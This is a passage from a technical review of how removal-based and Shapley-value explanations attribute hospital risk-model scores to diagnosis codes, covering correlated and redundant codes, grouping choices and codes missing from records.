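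The effect on an explanation can be large. Suppose the model had learned little about patients with only B and returned 0.05 for them instead of 0.15. The influence of A would rise from 0.25 to 0.35 under zeroing and from 0.22 to 0.31 under marginal removal. It would rise only from 0.02 to 0.03 under conditional removal, because that method multiplies the error by the small share of patients with only B.

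*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) studies the same problem in permutation importance, a common way to explain a model as a whole. The analyst shuffles one column of the data among the patients and measures how much the model's error rises, which amounts to marginal removal over a whole dataset. Shuffling breaks up combinations of features. In the worked example, shuffling column A raises the number of records with exactly one of the two codes from 20 per 1,000 to about 196. In the paper's own example, a model uses both pregnancy and gender, and shuffling creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

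They tested the effect on simulated data, using a known formula that related ten features to an outcome with fixed weights. Two of the features had a correlation of 0.9 and the same weight as three others. After training on 2,000 observations, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and small neural networks ranked the correlated pair above those three, and often above a feature with a weight 20% larger. Linear models ranked all the features correctly. The distortion therefore needs both correlated features and a flexible model. An analyst explaining a logistic regression can safely set codes to zero, since each code adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. In the Stanford network a code's contribution is not fixed, so setting it to zero can distort the explanation.

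A smaller simulation shows where the error comes from. The outcome depended only on one feature, *x*₁, but a second feature, *x*₂, was correlated with *x*₁. A random forest learned the right pattern wherever there were data. There were no data where one feature was high and the other low, and there the forest's predictions depended on both features. Shuffling creates many such points, so *x*₂ appears important.

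By Janzing and colleagues' reasoning, the forest does respond to *x*₂ in the corners, so an explanation that reports the response is correct. Hooker and Mentch would answer that no case from the real population falls there. They recommend retraining without the feature, shuffling it only among similar cases, or fitting a simpler model to imitate the original. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reach the same diagnosis and offer further remedies, including knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that keep the correlations but add no information about the outcome.

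Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, defends marginal removal but concedes that it can create impossible people, such as a child under 16 with a driver's licence. He regards this as a practical problem, caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation, that analysts can at least partly fix. He thinks conditional removal is flawed in principle.

### Credit for inputs that the model does not use

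The flaw appears in the first example given by Janzing and colleagues. The model is *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁, so it does not use *x*₂ at all. Both features are 0 or 1, each value is equally common, and the two always agree. For a patient with *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, the average output depends on which features the analyst keeps:

| Features kept | Conditional removal | Marginal removal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
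| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under conditional removal, adding *x*₂ to an empty feature set raises the output from 0.5 to 1, because *x*₁ can be inferred from *x*₂. The Shapley value then credits each feature with 0.25. Under marginal removal, *x*₁ gets 0.5 and *x*₂ gets 0, which matches the model's formula.

Rozenfeld works out the general case for a linear model with two standardised features. If the model gives *x*₁ a weight of zero and *x*₂ a weight of β₂, and their correlation is ρ, the Shapley value for *x*₁ under conditional removal is

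$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_2\,x_1.$$

When two features have a correlation of 0.9 and the model uses only one of them, with a weight of 1, conditional removal gives the unused feature credit equal to 45% of its own value. Rozenfeld traces this to a hidden assumption. The method fills in each feature from the other, as if *x*₁ caused *x*₂ in one half of the calculation and *x*₂ caused *x*₁ in the other half, although the data contain only a correlation.

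This objection does not apply to a procedure that removes one code at a time, as the Stanford method does. If a model does not use a code, its output is the same for every value of that code, so any average of those outputs equals the original score and the code's influence is zero under all three methods. Single deletions can instead assign zero influence to a feature that the model does use. In Janzing's example, the model uses only *x*₁, but conditional removal of *x*₁ leaves the output at 1 because *x*₁ can be inferred from *x*₂, so the influence of *x*₁ is zero.

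Covert and colleagues found something similar on images of handwritten digits. When they approximated conditional removal closely and removed one pixel at a time, the model's error hardly changed and the explanation was mostly noise. They concluded that conditional removal and removing features one at a time may not be compatible when features are strongly correlated. They also accept that conditional removal can make a feature the model doesn't use appear important, and suggest the interventional approach for users who want to know how the model calculates its predictions.

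Some researchers therefore choose a removal method to suit their purpose. As Rozenfeld describes it, the 2020 paper *True to the Model or True to the Data?* proposes marginal removal for explaining a model and conditional removal for studying relationships in the data. Rozenfeld rejects this compromise, but most of the dispute does seem to disappear once each side states what it wants to explain.

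### Training a new model without the code

Retraining ablation compares the model with a new one trained without the code, so it needs no replacement value and neither model receives an impossible record.

Suppose the original model in the worked example is optimal, meaning it returns the true risk for every combination of codes. Of the 110 patients with B, 100 also have A, and 40 of those die. Of the other 10, an average of 1.5 die. An optimal model that receives only B must therefore return 41.5 / 110 = 0.377 for all 110 patients. The influence of A is 0.02, the same as under conditional removal. Covert and colleagues prove that this agreement holds whenever every model is optimal.

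Alon, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosis Prevalence vs. Efficacy in Machine-learning Based Diagnostic Decision Support*, trained a neural network on MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, to identify the main diagnosis of an intensive-care admission from 50 candidates. They then retrained the network without each of the 51 input features in turn and scored each version by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of cases found.

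| Feature removed before retraining | F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | |
| Coronary atherosclerosis code | 0.240 | −0.040 |
| Atrial fibrillation code | 0.249 | −0.031 |
| Marital status | 0.265 | −0.015 |
| All demographic features | 0.279 | −0.001 |
| Age | 0.285 | +0.004 |
| Religion | 0.290 | +0.010 |
| Lactate | 0.294 | +0.013 |

An optimal model cannot do worse with an extra feature, so the gains from removing features at the bottom of the table come from imperfect training or chance. Lactate, a blood test that doctors use to recognise shock and sepsis, is relevant in intensive care. Marital status appears to matter when removed by itself, but removing it together with the other demographic features barely reduces performance. Alon and colleagues report one run for each removal, and a network trained twice on the same data can give slightly different scores. Repeated runs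 would show how many of the smaller changes are real.

Even with perfect training, the result describes the data and the learning method rather than the model a hospital has installed. In the worked example, the installed model adds 0.25 to the risk score of anyone with A. If a clerk enters A by mistake for a patient on chemotherapy, the score is 0.25 too high. Retraining would not reveal this weakness, because a new model would learn to rely on B, and the influence of A would be put at 0.02.

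Retraining also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a new network for every code. Training one additional model, called a surrogate, takes less. The surrogate learns to imitate the original model while random sets of features are hidden from the surrogate. In an experiment by Covert and colleagues on census records with 12 features, explanations from a surrogate came closest to those from separately trained models, though a few were far off. In hospital data, the marker for a hidden feature would have to be something other than zero, because zero already means that the patient does not have the code.

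### Deleting events from a sequence

When a model reads a record as a list of events, an analyst can delete an event without replacing it. *MOTOR* (2023), which describes such a model, explains that a missing item generates no code and that the times attached to the other events should let the model learn what gaps mean. The shortened record therefore has an ordinary format, but its content can still be implausible. Deleting the cancer diagnosis leaves the chemotherapy in place, just as it does in a row of counts.

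Deletion can also change which other events these models process. MOTOR limits attention, the step in which the model relates events to each other, to windows of 512 events. Removing one event shifts its neighbours and can bring another event into the window, and that event may cause part of the change in the output. A similar problem may affect tests in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) that leave out whole categories of events, such as all medications or all laboratory results. The paper converts each record to text of at most 8,192 tokens, or word pieces. If the full record exceeded that limit, removing a category would make room for entries that were previously cut off.

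Leaving out a category produces a measurable effect, but deleting a single event would probably change little in most cases. Testing every event would also take thousands of runs per patient, since the records in *X-FEMR* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contain about 2,400 events on average and up to 7,888. Huang and colleagues instead trained a smaller transformer to imitate the predictions of the original 141-million-parameter model, then applied SHAP to the imitation. The result explains the original only as far as the imitation is accurate.

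Other researchers delete or replace stretches of time. In *TRIAGE* (2026), an analyst can remove measurements from an intensive-care record by range of values, time window or both, erasing only the readings above 120, for example, or only those from the first six hours. The method in *Interpreting Black-Box Models using Hierarchical and Temporal Feature Abstractions* (Sood, 2021) replaces a stretch of one patient's measurements with the same stretch from another patient. This is marginal removal applied to time. The substituted readings are realistic in themselves but may not fit the rest of the patient's record. For a model that predicts death in hospital from MIMIC-III data, the method identified 31 of 76 features as important, along with the period in which each one mattered.

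### A healthy version of the same patient

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard for medicine, called semantic missingness. The replacement for a patient's data should in effect describe the same patient without the disease. It must give the model no evidence of the disease, be medically plausible, and stay close to the original data.

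The idea comes from work on images that used an explanation method called Integrated Gradients. The method starts from a reference image, changes it gradually into the patient's image, and adds up how strongly each pixel moves the output along the way. A pixel that has the same value in both images gets no credit. A black reference image, the equivalent of zeroing, is therefore a poor choice when the disease appears as low values. In some disorders of the oesophagus, for example, the normal pressure waves are absent, and a recording shows low values where they should be. A reference of zeros closely matches those values, so the explanation gives them little credit.

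Geiger and colleagues trained two kinds of generative model to produce a healthy version of each image. They then measured how much of the explanation fell outside the region annotators had marked as diseased. Lower values are better.

| Data | Zeros | Average healthy image | Best generated healthy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure recordings of the oesophagus | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
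| Brain MRI scans | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

The generated versions did better on all three datasets, by up to 15% relative to zeros. Using the average healthy image, a simpler option, did worse than zeros on brain scans. Even in the best case, 60% to 85% of the explanation lay outside the marked region.

Agreement with marked regions measures whether an explanation is plausible, but a classifier may well use information from elsewhere in the image. Geiger and colleagues found a hint of this. They took the explanation based on zeros, erased everything outside the marked region, and deleted pixels from the images in the order it ranked them. If the classifier relied mainly on the marked region, its confidence should have fallen quickly, but it did not on any dataset. They could not tell whether the classifier was using other regions or reacting to the distorted images.

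None of these data are coded records. Geiger and colleagues mention one earlier method for tabular medical records, by Duell, Seisenberger and Fan (2023), which also uses an altered patient as the reference, but it was not compared with other references. Applying this idea to codes would mean deleting a disease along with the scans, drugs and visits related to it. For the patient with A and B, the healthy version has neither code, and the risk falls from 0.40 to 0.05. This drop of 0.35 reflects the cancer and its treatment together. This describes a patient without the disease better than deleting one code does, but someone has to decide which records are related to the disease. If a generative model decides, its errors become part of the explanation.

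### Which choice answers which question

| Question | Procedure | Result in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| What would this model return if the entry were not in the record? | Zeroing | 0.25 |
| How much does this patient's value move the score, compared with values in the whole population? | Marginal removal | 0.22 |
| How much does the entry add to what the rest of the record already indicates? | Conditional removal | 0.02 |
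| How much would a new model lose without this code? | Retraining ablation | 0.02, if both models are optimal |
| How does the score compare with that of a similar patient without the disease? | Healthy version of the record | 0.35, for A and B together |

A doctor who suspects a wrong entry, such as the mistaken brain-tumour code at Stanford, needs zeroing because it gives the score for the corrected record. That record is also plausible, since the patient had no tumour and probably little else in it suggested one. Conditional removal would give nearly the same score, because few patients with otherwise similar records have the code, which makes *q* close to zero.

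The methods give different results when the rest of the record supports the code. For the Stanford patient who scored 0.909, the liver cancer code had an influence of 0.1299. Suppose that 80% of patients with the same scans, drugs and rectal cancer also have the liver code. If the printed influence is a fall in probability, and the code counts only as present or absent, conditional removal would reduce it to about 0.026. Conditional removal gives each code less influence when the illness is better documented. A report based on it could therefore show a palliative-care team almost no influence from any cancer code for a patient whose cancer appears throughout the record.

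## Redundant and interacting codes

Zeroing a code can also understate how much a well-documented illness affects the model's score. When several codes record the same disease, deleting one leaves the others in place, so the score may change little. In other records, two codes raise the predicted risk only in combination, and deleting them one at a time attributes the whole effect to each code.

### Two small models

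Suppose a patient has both code L, for liver cancer, and code R, for rectal cancer. The table gives the risks that two hypothetical models return.

| Codes in the record | "Either" model | "Both" model |
|---|---|---|
| L and R | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| L only | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| R only | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the "either" model, deleting L or R alone changes nothing because the other code is still there. Each code has an influence of zero, although deleting both lowers the risk by 0.80. In the "both" model, deleting either code alone lowers the risk by 0.80. The influences add up to 1.60, which is twice the joint effect and more than any probability can fall.

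*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates the "either" case with the expression (1 OR 1), which equals 1. Someone who can see only one of the numbers still knows the answer is 1, so hiding one number at a time makes both seem irrelevant. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) calls this saturation, because the inputs have already pushed the output to its limit.

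*Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (2026) gives the two patterns medical definitions. Findings are redundant if the presence of one reduces the diagnostic value of the other, and synergistic if together they are much stronger evidence than either alone. An interaction term measures both patterns. If *v*(*S*) is the model's output for a record that contains only the codes in *S*, the interaction between L and R is

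$$I_{LR} = v(L,R) - v(L) - v(R) + v(\emptyset).$$

The interaction *I* is −0.80 in the "either" model and +0.80 in the "both" model. The influence of L equals what L adds to an empty record plus *I*, and the same holds for R. The sum of the two influences therefore counts *I* twice, while the joint effect includes it only once, so the sum is 0.80 too low in the "either" model and 0.80 too high in the "both" model.

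### Why the influences of the 0.946 patient are so small

The 81-year-old Stanford patient scored 0.946, and the fifteen influences on the published list add up to 0.0187. Influences can be this small because codes overlap, or because probability changes little with log-odds when it is near 1. Lowering the log-odds by 0.10 reduces a risk of 0.50 by 0.025, but reduces a risk of 0.946 by only 0.005.

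Converting the influences to log-odds removes the effect of the scale. The figures below are based on interpreting the printed influences as falls in probability. If they are falls in log-probability instead, the values in the last column become 0.09 and 0.93.

| Patient's score | Deleted code | Printed influence | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.946 | History of bladder cancer | 0.0051 | 0.096 |
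| 0.909 | Cancer spread to the liver | 0.1299 | 1.04 |

On the log-odds scale, the liver code still has about eleven times the effect of the bladder code. If deleting the bladder code had lowered the log-odds by 1.04, the score would have fallen from 0.946 to 0.861, a drop of 0.085. The flattening of the probability scale near 1 can therefore explain a drop of 0.085 instead of 0.130, but not a drop of only 0.005.

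Many small, separate effects cannot plausibly explain the high score, even though the record contains 76 different diagnosis and procedure codes. The published list gives the five largest influences in each category, so no unlisted diagnosis or procedure can have an influence above 0.0007, or about 0.014 in log-odds. Even if all 67 unlisted codes and a few unlisted summary statistics reached that limit, all the influences in the record would add up to only about 1.35 in log-odds. Subtracting this from the patient's 2.86 leaves 1.51, a risk of about 0.82. If the effects were additive, an empty record would get that score, which is hardly credible in a population where 7% die. The codes must overlap, or the network must respond to them in some other way that single deletions miss.

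The table does not show which codes overlap. The bladder and prostate cancer codes may substitute for each other, or the scans, consultations and days in hospital may together identify a very sick patient whichever diagnosis the analyst deletes. The old cancers might also have little effect even if both were deleted. Avati and colleagues deleted only one code at a time, so a reader cannot test any of these possibilities, although one more run without both cancers would have tested the first.

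The table also cannot show where the ceiling arises, which may be inside the network instead of at its output. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) gradually brightened images from black and found that a large image classifier's score usually stopped rising at about a fifth of full intensity, even for images whose final score was well below 1. Layers in the middle of the network levelled off too. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) found that removing the final conversion to probabilities did not always solve the problem. For example, in a photograph of two zebras, either animal is enough for the classifier to recognise a zebra. Switching to log-odds therefore corrects for a flat scale but not for overlapping evidence.

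For the patient who scored 0.909, the 19 listed influences add up to 0.86. The procedure does not make influences add up to any particular total, so this sum does not show that they account for almost all of the score.

### Deleting codes together

The simplest remedy is to delete related codes together. Removing both L and R gives the correct value of 0.80 in both toy models, and the method takes only one run per group. However, a group's influence does not show which code mattered or whether the model needed all of them. Someone also has to decide which codes belong together.

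Deleting codes in pairs avoids that decision. An average record with 74 codes has 2,701 pairs, so testing every code and every pair takes 2,776 runs, including the original. The fullest record, with up to 892 codes, takes almost 400,000 runs. The results also show how codes interact. Two codes are redundant if deleting them together lowers the score by more than the sum of their separate influences, and they depend on each other if it lowers the score by less.

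Deleting codes in pairs can still miss larger overlaps. If any one of three cancer codes is enough for a score of 0.90, deleting any two leaves the score at 0.90. Testing all groups of three adds another 64,824 runs for the average record and can still miss overlaps, because a patient with a long illness may have ten codes that all indicate the same disease.

An analyst can instead search for the smallest set of codes that preserves the score. This takes fewer runs but can omit redundant codes. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested explanation methods on images with two patches, either of which was enough for the classifier's output. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient region tended to highlight only one patch. In a hospital record with two cancer codes, either of which is enough for the score, such a method would report one and omit the other, and the choice between them would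 be arbitrary.

### Shapley values

A fairer way to divide credit comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should share what its members earn together. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, treats codes as players and the model's output as the earnings. It adds the codes to an empty record one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how far the score rises when a given code arrives. For code *i* among *n* codes in the set *N*,

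$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the codes in *S* come before *i*. Single deletion uses only the term in which *S* contains all the other codes.

With two codes there are two orders:

| Model | Rise from L when L comes first | Rise from L when R comes first | Shapley value of L |
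|---|---|---|---|
| "Either" | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 | 0.40 |
| "Both" | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.40 |

By symmetry, R also gets 0.40. The shares add up to 0.80 in both models, so the total credit is no longer zero or too large.

Four rules lead to this formula and no other:

- The shares add up to the whole change in the score.
- Codes with identical effects get equal shares.
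- A code that never changes the score gets zero.
- If a model's output is the sum of two other outputs, each code's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee used this uniqueness to argue for SHAP.

The exact calculation needs the score for every subset of the codes. For 74 codes, that means 2⁷⁴ (about 1.9 × 10²²) runs, which would take about 600,000 years at a billion runs per second. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works for every model.

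Analysts therefore sample. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give a procedure that works for any classifier. Adapted to zeroing, it has four steps:

1. Put the patient's codes in a random order.
2. Build a record from the codes that come before the one of interest, and run the model.
3. Add the code of interest and run the model again.
4. Record the difference, repeat with new orders and average.

They calculate that being 99% sure of an error below 0.01 takes about 65,000 samples per feature in the worst case. With two runs per sample, 74 codes would need 9.6 million runs, compared with at most 77 for single deletions. In their experiments, about a thousand samples per feature were usually enough for a reasonably small error, which reduces the total to 148,000 runs. They considered the method less suitable for models with several hundred features, since one explanation with 279 features took more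 than an hour on a laptop of the time. Zeroing keeps the number of features down because absent codes are already zero and don't change. Marginal removal would give absent codes values from other patients, so all 13,654 Stanford features would have to be included.

Newer methods use each run more efficiently, for example by following every random order with its reverse. *Shapley Values* (2025) examines why a single pair of orders in this paired sampling gives the exact answer when no interaction involves more than two features. An average record would then need only 148 runs. The condition fails when three codes can replace one another. If any one of them raises the risk by 0.80 and the others then add nothing, one pair of orders gives them 0.40, 0 and 0.40 instead of 0.27 each.

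Other estimators fit a simple model to the scores of sampled subsets and calculate the Shapley values from it. *ShapleyOG* (2026) proposes an adaptive alternative to the usual sampling schemes, which are fixed before the analyst has seen any scores. All of these methods still estimate the Shapley value, so they do not address objections to the Shapley value itself.

### The case against Shapley values

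L and R each get a Shapley value of 0.40 whether the toy model needs one cancer code or both, so an analyst who sees only these values cannot tell the two models apart. The difference matters to a doctor who suspects that one code is wrong. Single deletion shows it, because deleting the wrong code leaves the "either" model's score at 0.90 but lowers the "both" model's score to 0.10.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, make the most thorough case against the method. Some of their objections are mathematical:

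- **Duplicates change the shares.** Suppose the hospital records rectal cancer under a second code, D, that always accompanies R, and any of the three codes gives a score of 0.90. The shares of L, R and D become 0.27 each. L has lost a third of its credit and rectal cancer has risen from 0.40 to 0.53, although no patient's score has changed.
- **The fourth rule is there for convenience.** Dropping it would allow other ways of sharing, and Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". It suits models that add up separate effects. If a model multiplies independent features that average zero, each feature gets an equal share whatever its value. For inputs of 10 and 0.1 the output is 1, and both inputs get 0.5.
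- **The choice of removal method still matters.** Shapley values inherit the weaknesses of marginal or conditional removal, whichever the analyst uses.

Kumar and colleagues also object that Shapley values don't match what people want from an explanation. The values usually explain why a score differs from the average, but the average score may not belong to any real patient. People also prefer some causes to others, which the paper illustrates with an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. Asked why a beetle with both mutations has long wings, people would name the temperature, because without it the wings would have been normal. If long wings raise a model's output by 0.80, the Shapley values are 0.53 for the temperature and 0.13 for each mutation. Single deletion gives 0.80, 0 and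 0, which is closer to the answer people would give.

A large Shapley value is also a poor guide to which way to change a feature. For the model *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has mean 0 and variance 1, a person with *x* = 1 has a Shapley value of +2. Raising *x* would still lower the output, which is already at its maximum.

The choice of scale also causes disagreement. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, explained the same logistic model on the scales of log-odds, probability and the final yes-or-no decision. The sign of a feature's Shapley value and the top-ranked feature could both change with the scale. In their two-feature setting, a person whose values are both average gets zero for each feature on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, both features get a positive value if the model's typical output is above one half, because knowing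 a value narrows the range of possible risks. An analyst can't avoid this by averaging probabilities first and converting afterwards, since *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that the log-odds of an average probability generally differ from the average of the log-odds.

Some statisticians would go back to leaving out one feature at a time. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2024), in *Feature Importance*, argue that Shapley values do not remove the effects of correlation, and they question whether rules from game theory suit the problem. They recommend a modified form of retraining ablation, but admit that correcting for correlation creates other biases. *Null importance* (2026) treats the two approaches as measuring different things. Leaving out a feature measures what it adds to the full model, while Shapley values measure what it contributes on average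 across all smaller sets of features.

One defense, for duplicates, comes from Frye, Feige and Rowat, who proposed averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If R always precedes D, then D adds nothing and gets zero. Kumar and colleagues object that the explanation then depends on how much the analyst knows about causes. The toy models support this objection, because if a cancer diagnosis must precede the chemotherapy code, the diagnosis gets the full 0.80 in an "either" model and nothing in a "both" model.

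An analyst can respond to the objection about averages by choosing a more relevant comparison group. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) explains diabetes predictions by comparing patients only with older men, a group at higher risk. The values for age and sex then drop towards zero, leaving mainly factors such as body mass index and blood pressure in the explanation. This makes the question clearer, but the analyst's choice of group now influences the answer.

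Covert and colleagues favour the Shapley value over other ways of dividing credit because of its game-theoretic properties. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, defend it more modestly. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, so choosing a method means choosing which rules to keep, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Their defence is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that uniqueness makes the Shapley value the correct explanation. It also leaves the "either" and "both" models with identical values, so an analyst can distinguish them only by reporting the interaction as well.

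### How the choice of groups changes a ranking

Grouping matters even more for Shapley values than for single deletions. If an empty record scored 0.07, the Shapley values for the patient who scored 0.946 would sum to 0.876, and an equal split among 76 codes would give each about 0.012. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) therefore treats whole groups as the players. With ten groups, an exact calculation takes 1,024 model runs, however many codes the groups contain.

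How codes are grouped can change which disease ranks first. For example, a model might start at 0.10, add 0.30 if the record contains L or R, and add 0.20 if it contains a heart failure code. A patient with all three codes would score 0.60.

| Method | Liver cancer (L) | Rectal cancer (R) | Heart failure | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion, separate codes | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | Heart failure |
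| Shapley value, separate codes | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Heart failure |
| Either method, cancers grouped | 0.30 together | | 0.20 | Cancer |

A catalogue that groups codes by organ would put liver cancer with liver disease and rectal cancer with bowel disease, and heart failure would still rank first. One that groups them by type of disease would rank cancer first. Both catalogues are medically sensible, and the ranking changes even though the model does not. A coding system that divides a disease into many codes makes each code look less important.

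Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by meaning or by how strongly they depend on each other. They say there is no gold standard and recommend trying several groupings. A group's Shapley value equals the sum of its members' values if the groups are independent and the model adds up the groups' separate effects, as in this example with zeroing. In their simulations with conditional removal, the gap between the two grew as the correlation between groups increased. The two also differed for independent groups when a nonlinear model combined features from different groups.

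Even merging values of a single feature can change a ranking. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports SHAP explanations of income predictions from American census data. For one person, age had a weight of 0.99 and ranked first. When the researchers replaced exact ages with twelve bands of equal width, without changing the model, age's weight fell to 0.37 and it ranked fifth. In other cases age moved by as many as 20 places, and merging two racial categories could reduce the importance of race almost to zero. Hwang and colleagues warn that a vendor could regroup values in this way to hide discrimination. A hospital can reduce the risk by choosing its code groups and age bands before anyone sees an explanation.

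## What a missing code means in a hospital record

Every method described so far changes a row of numbers. To interpret the result as a statement about a patient, a clinician also has to decide what a record without the code would mean. A diagnosis code appears only after the patient comes to the hospital, a doctor suspects the disease or orders a test, someone writes the diagnosis down, and a coder enters it, often for billing. If anyone skips a step, the count stays at zero. A zero can therefore carry information about the patient or the care they received, which is called informative absence.

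### Three patients with the same row

Suppose an analyst deletes the diabetes code from a patient's record. The shortened record fits three different people:

- someone who never had diabetes
- someone who has diabetes that nobody recorded, because no doctor tested for it or because the diagnosis appears only in a free-text note
- someone whose clinic knows about the diabetes but codes it differently, for example by entering the code once and never repeating it

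A classifier's output depends only on the row. These three people have the same row, so they get the same score. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, write the recorded value as

$$\tilde{x} = x \cdot \xi,$$

where *x* is the true value and *ξ* is 1 if the hospital records it and 0 if it does not. A recorded 1 means that both are 1, but a recorded 0 means only that at least one of them is 0. They also show that the recorded data do not in general reveal how often *ξ* is 0, so collecting more records of the same kind does not help. Laboratory values are easier to handle, because a designer can add a feature that marks untested patients. A count of codes has no such marker.

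The model's output for a zero is an average over all patients with the same recorded values. For example, of 1,000 patients who match on everything else, 200 might have diabetes, and the hospital might code 160 of them. The other 40 would have a zero for diabetes.

| Group | Patients | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, coded | 160 | 0.30 |
| Diabetes, not coded | 40 | 0.30 |
| No diabetes | 800 | 0.05 |

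If 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the hospital codes it for 160 of them, 840 patients lack the code, including 40 who have the disease. If the risk of the outcome is 0.30 with the disease and 0.05 without it, an optimal model returns 0.30 for patients with the code and (40 × 0.30 + 800 × 0.05) / 840 = 0.062 for those without it. Deleting the code therefore lowers the score by 0.238, which is the code's influence. If the hospital had coded only 80 of the 200, an optimal model would return 0.083 for patients without the code, and the influence would be 0.217. The disease is equally dangerous in both cases, so the influence differs only because of the coding.

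### How often the code is missing

A missing vaccination code is weak evidence that a patient was not vaccinated. Zhou and colleagues worked with a regional healthcare provider whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. According to the CDC, the American public health agency, between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose, many of them probably at pharmacies or stadiums that never informed the hospital. If the tested adults resembled the region, 59% to 84% of those without the code had been vaccinated.

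In *Temporal relationship of computed and structured diagnoses in electronic health record data*, Schulz, Young and colleagues (2021) compared diagnosis codes with measurements for common chronic diseases at Yale New Haven Health, a hospital group in Connecticut. They looked for patients with two above-threshold readings at least 30 days apart, then checked whether and when anyone entered the matching diagnosis.

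| Condition | Threshold | Patients who met it | Never coded, among those with no earlier code | Never coded, among all who met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | Blood pressure 140/90 | 245,711 | 39.8% | 23% |
| High blood lipids | LDL cholesterol 130 mg/dl | 45,098 | 21.6% | 14% |
| Diabetes | Hemoglobin A1c 6.5% | 45,460 | 5.2% | 2% |

The last column, calculated from Schulz and colleagues' figures, includes patients who already had the code before their first high reading. Two high readings are not the same as a diagnosis, and a doctor may have had reasons not to make one. Schulz and colleagues did not investigate why codes were missing.

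Codes can also be recorded late. Among patients who received a code only after the second high reading, the mean delay was 389 days for hypertension, 198 for high lipids and 166 for diabetes. The Stanford model uses one year of history, so a patient could have high blood pressure for that entire year and still have a zero for hypertension.

When patients use several hospitals, the data from one may lack critical events that happened at another, as Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) point out in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*.

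### Payment and coding habits

How often a code recurs depends partly on whether practices are paid for managing the condition. General practices in England receive about a tenth of their funding through the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which pays them for meeting targets on a list of chronic conditions. *Identifying potential biases in code sequences in primary care electronic healthcare records* (Beaney, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports on 3.1 million adults who developed at least one of 208 long-term conditions between 2015 and 2019. After diagnosis, conditions in the scheme received an average of 1.03 further codes per year, compared with 0.32 for the others.

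If codes arrived at random at these rates, 36% of patients with a condition in the scheme would have no new code in a given year, compared with 73% for a condition outside it. A model that uses only the past year of records would therefore be given a zero for most patients with a condition outside the scheme, even a lifelong one. Only 5% of patients with spina bifida, for instance, had their condition coded at least once every two years on average. Payment probably explains only part of the gap, because the scheme covers diseases such as diabetes that need regular review anyway.

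Practices that often coded conditions in the scheme also tended to code the others often (correlation 0.88), and patients' age, sex, ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation did not explain the differences between practices. Beaney and colleagues could not determine whether practices differed because of how often patients used the service or how carefully staff coded. In the second year after diagnosis, code rates were 21% lower for conditions diagnosed in 2019 than for those diagnosed in 2015, because follow-up of the 2019 diagnoses overlapped with the pandemic.

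The cost of a treatment can affect whether a hospital patient gets a diagnosis code. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of two fluids for patients with sepsis. Albumin costs more than crystalloids, which are salt solutions, so patients who receive albumin are more likely to get a billing code for sepsis. Among patients who receive crystalloids, only the most severe cases get the code. Deleting the code from a crystalloid patient's record therefore removes a sign of severe illness, but an albumin patient's code may mainly reflect the expensive treatment.

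### Records grow with illness

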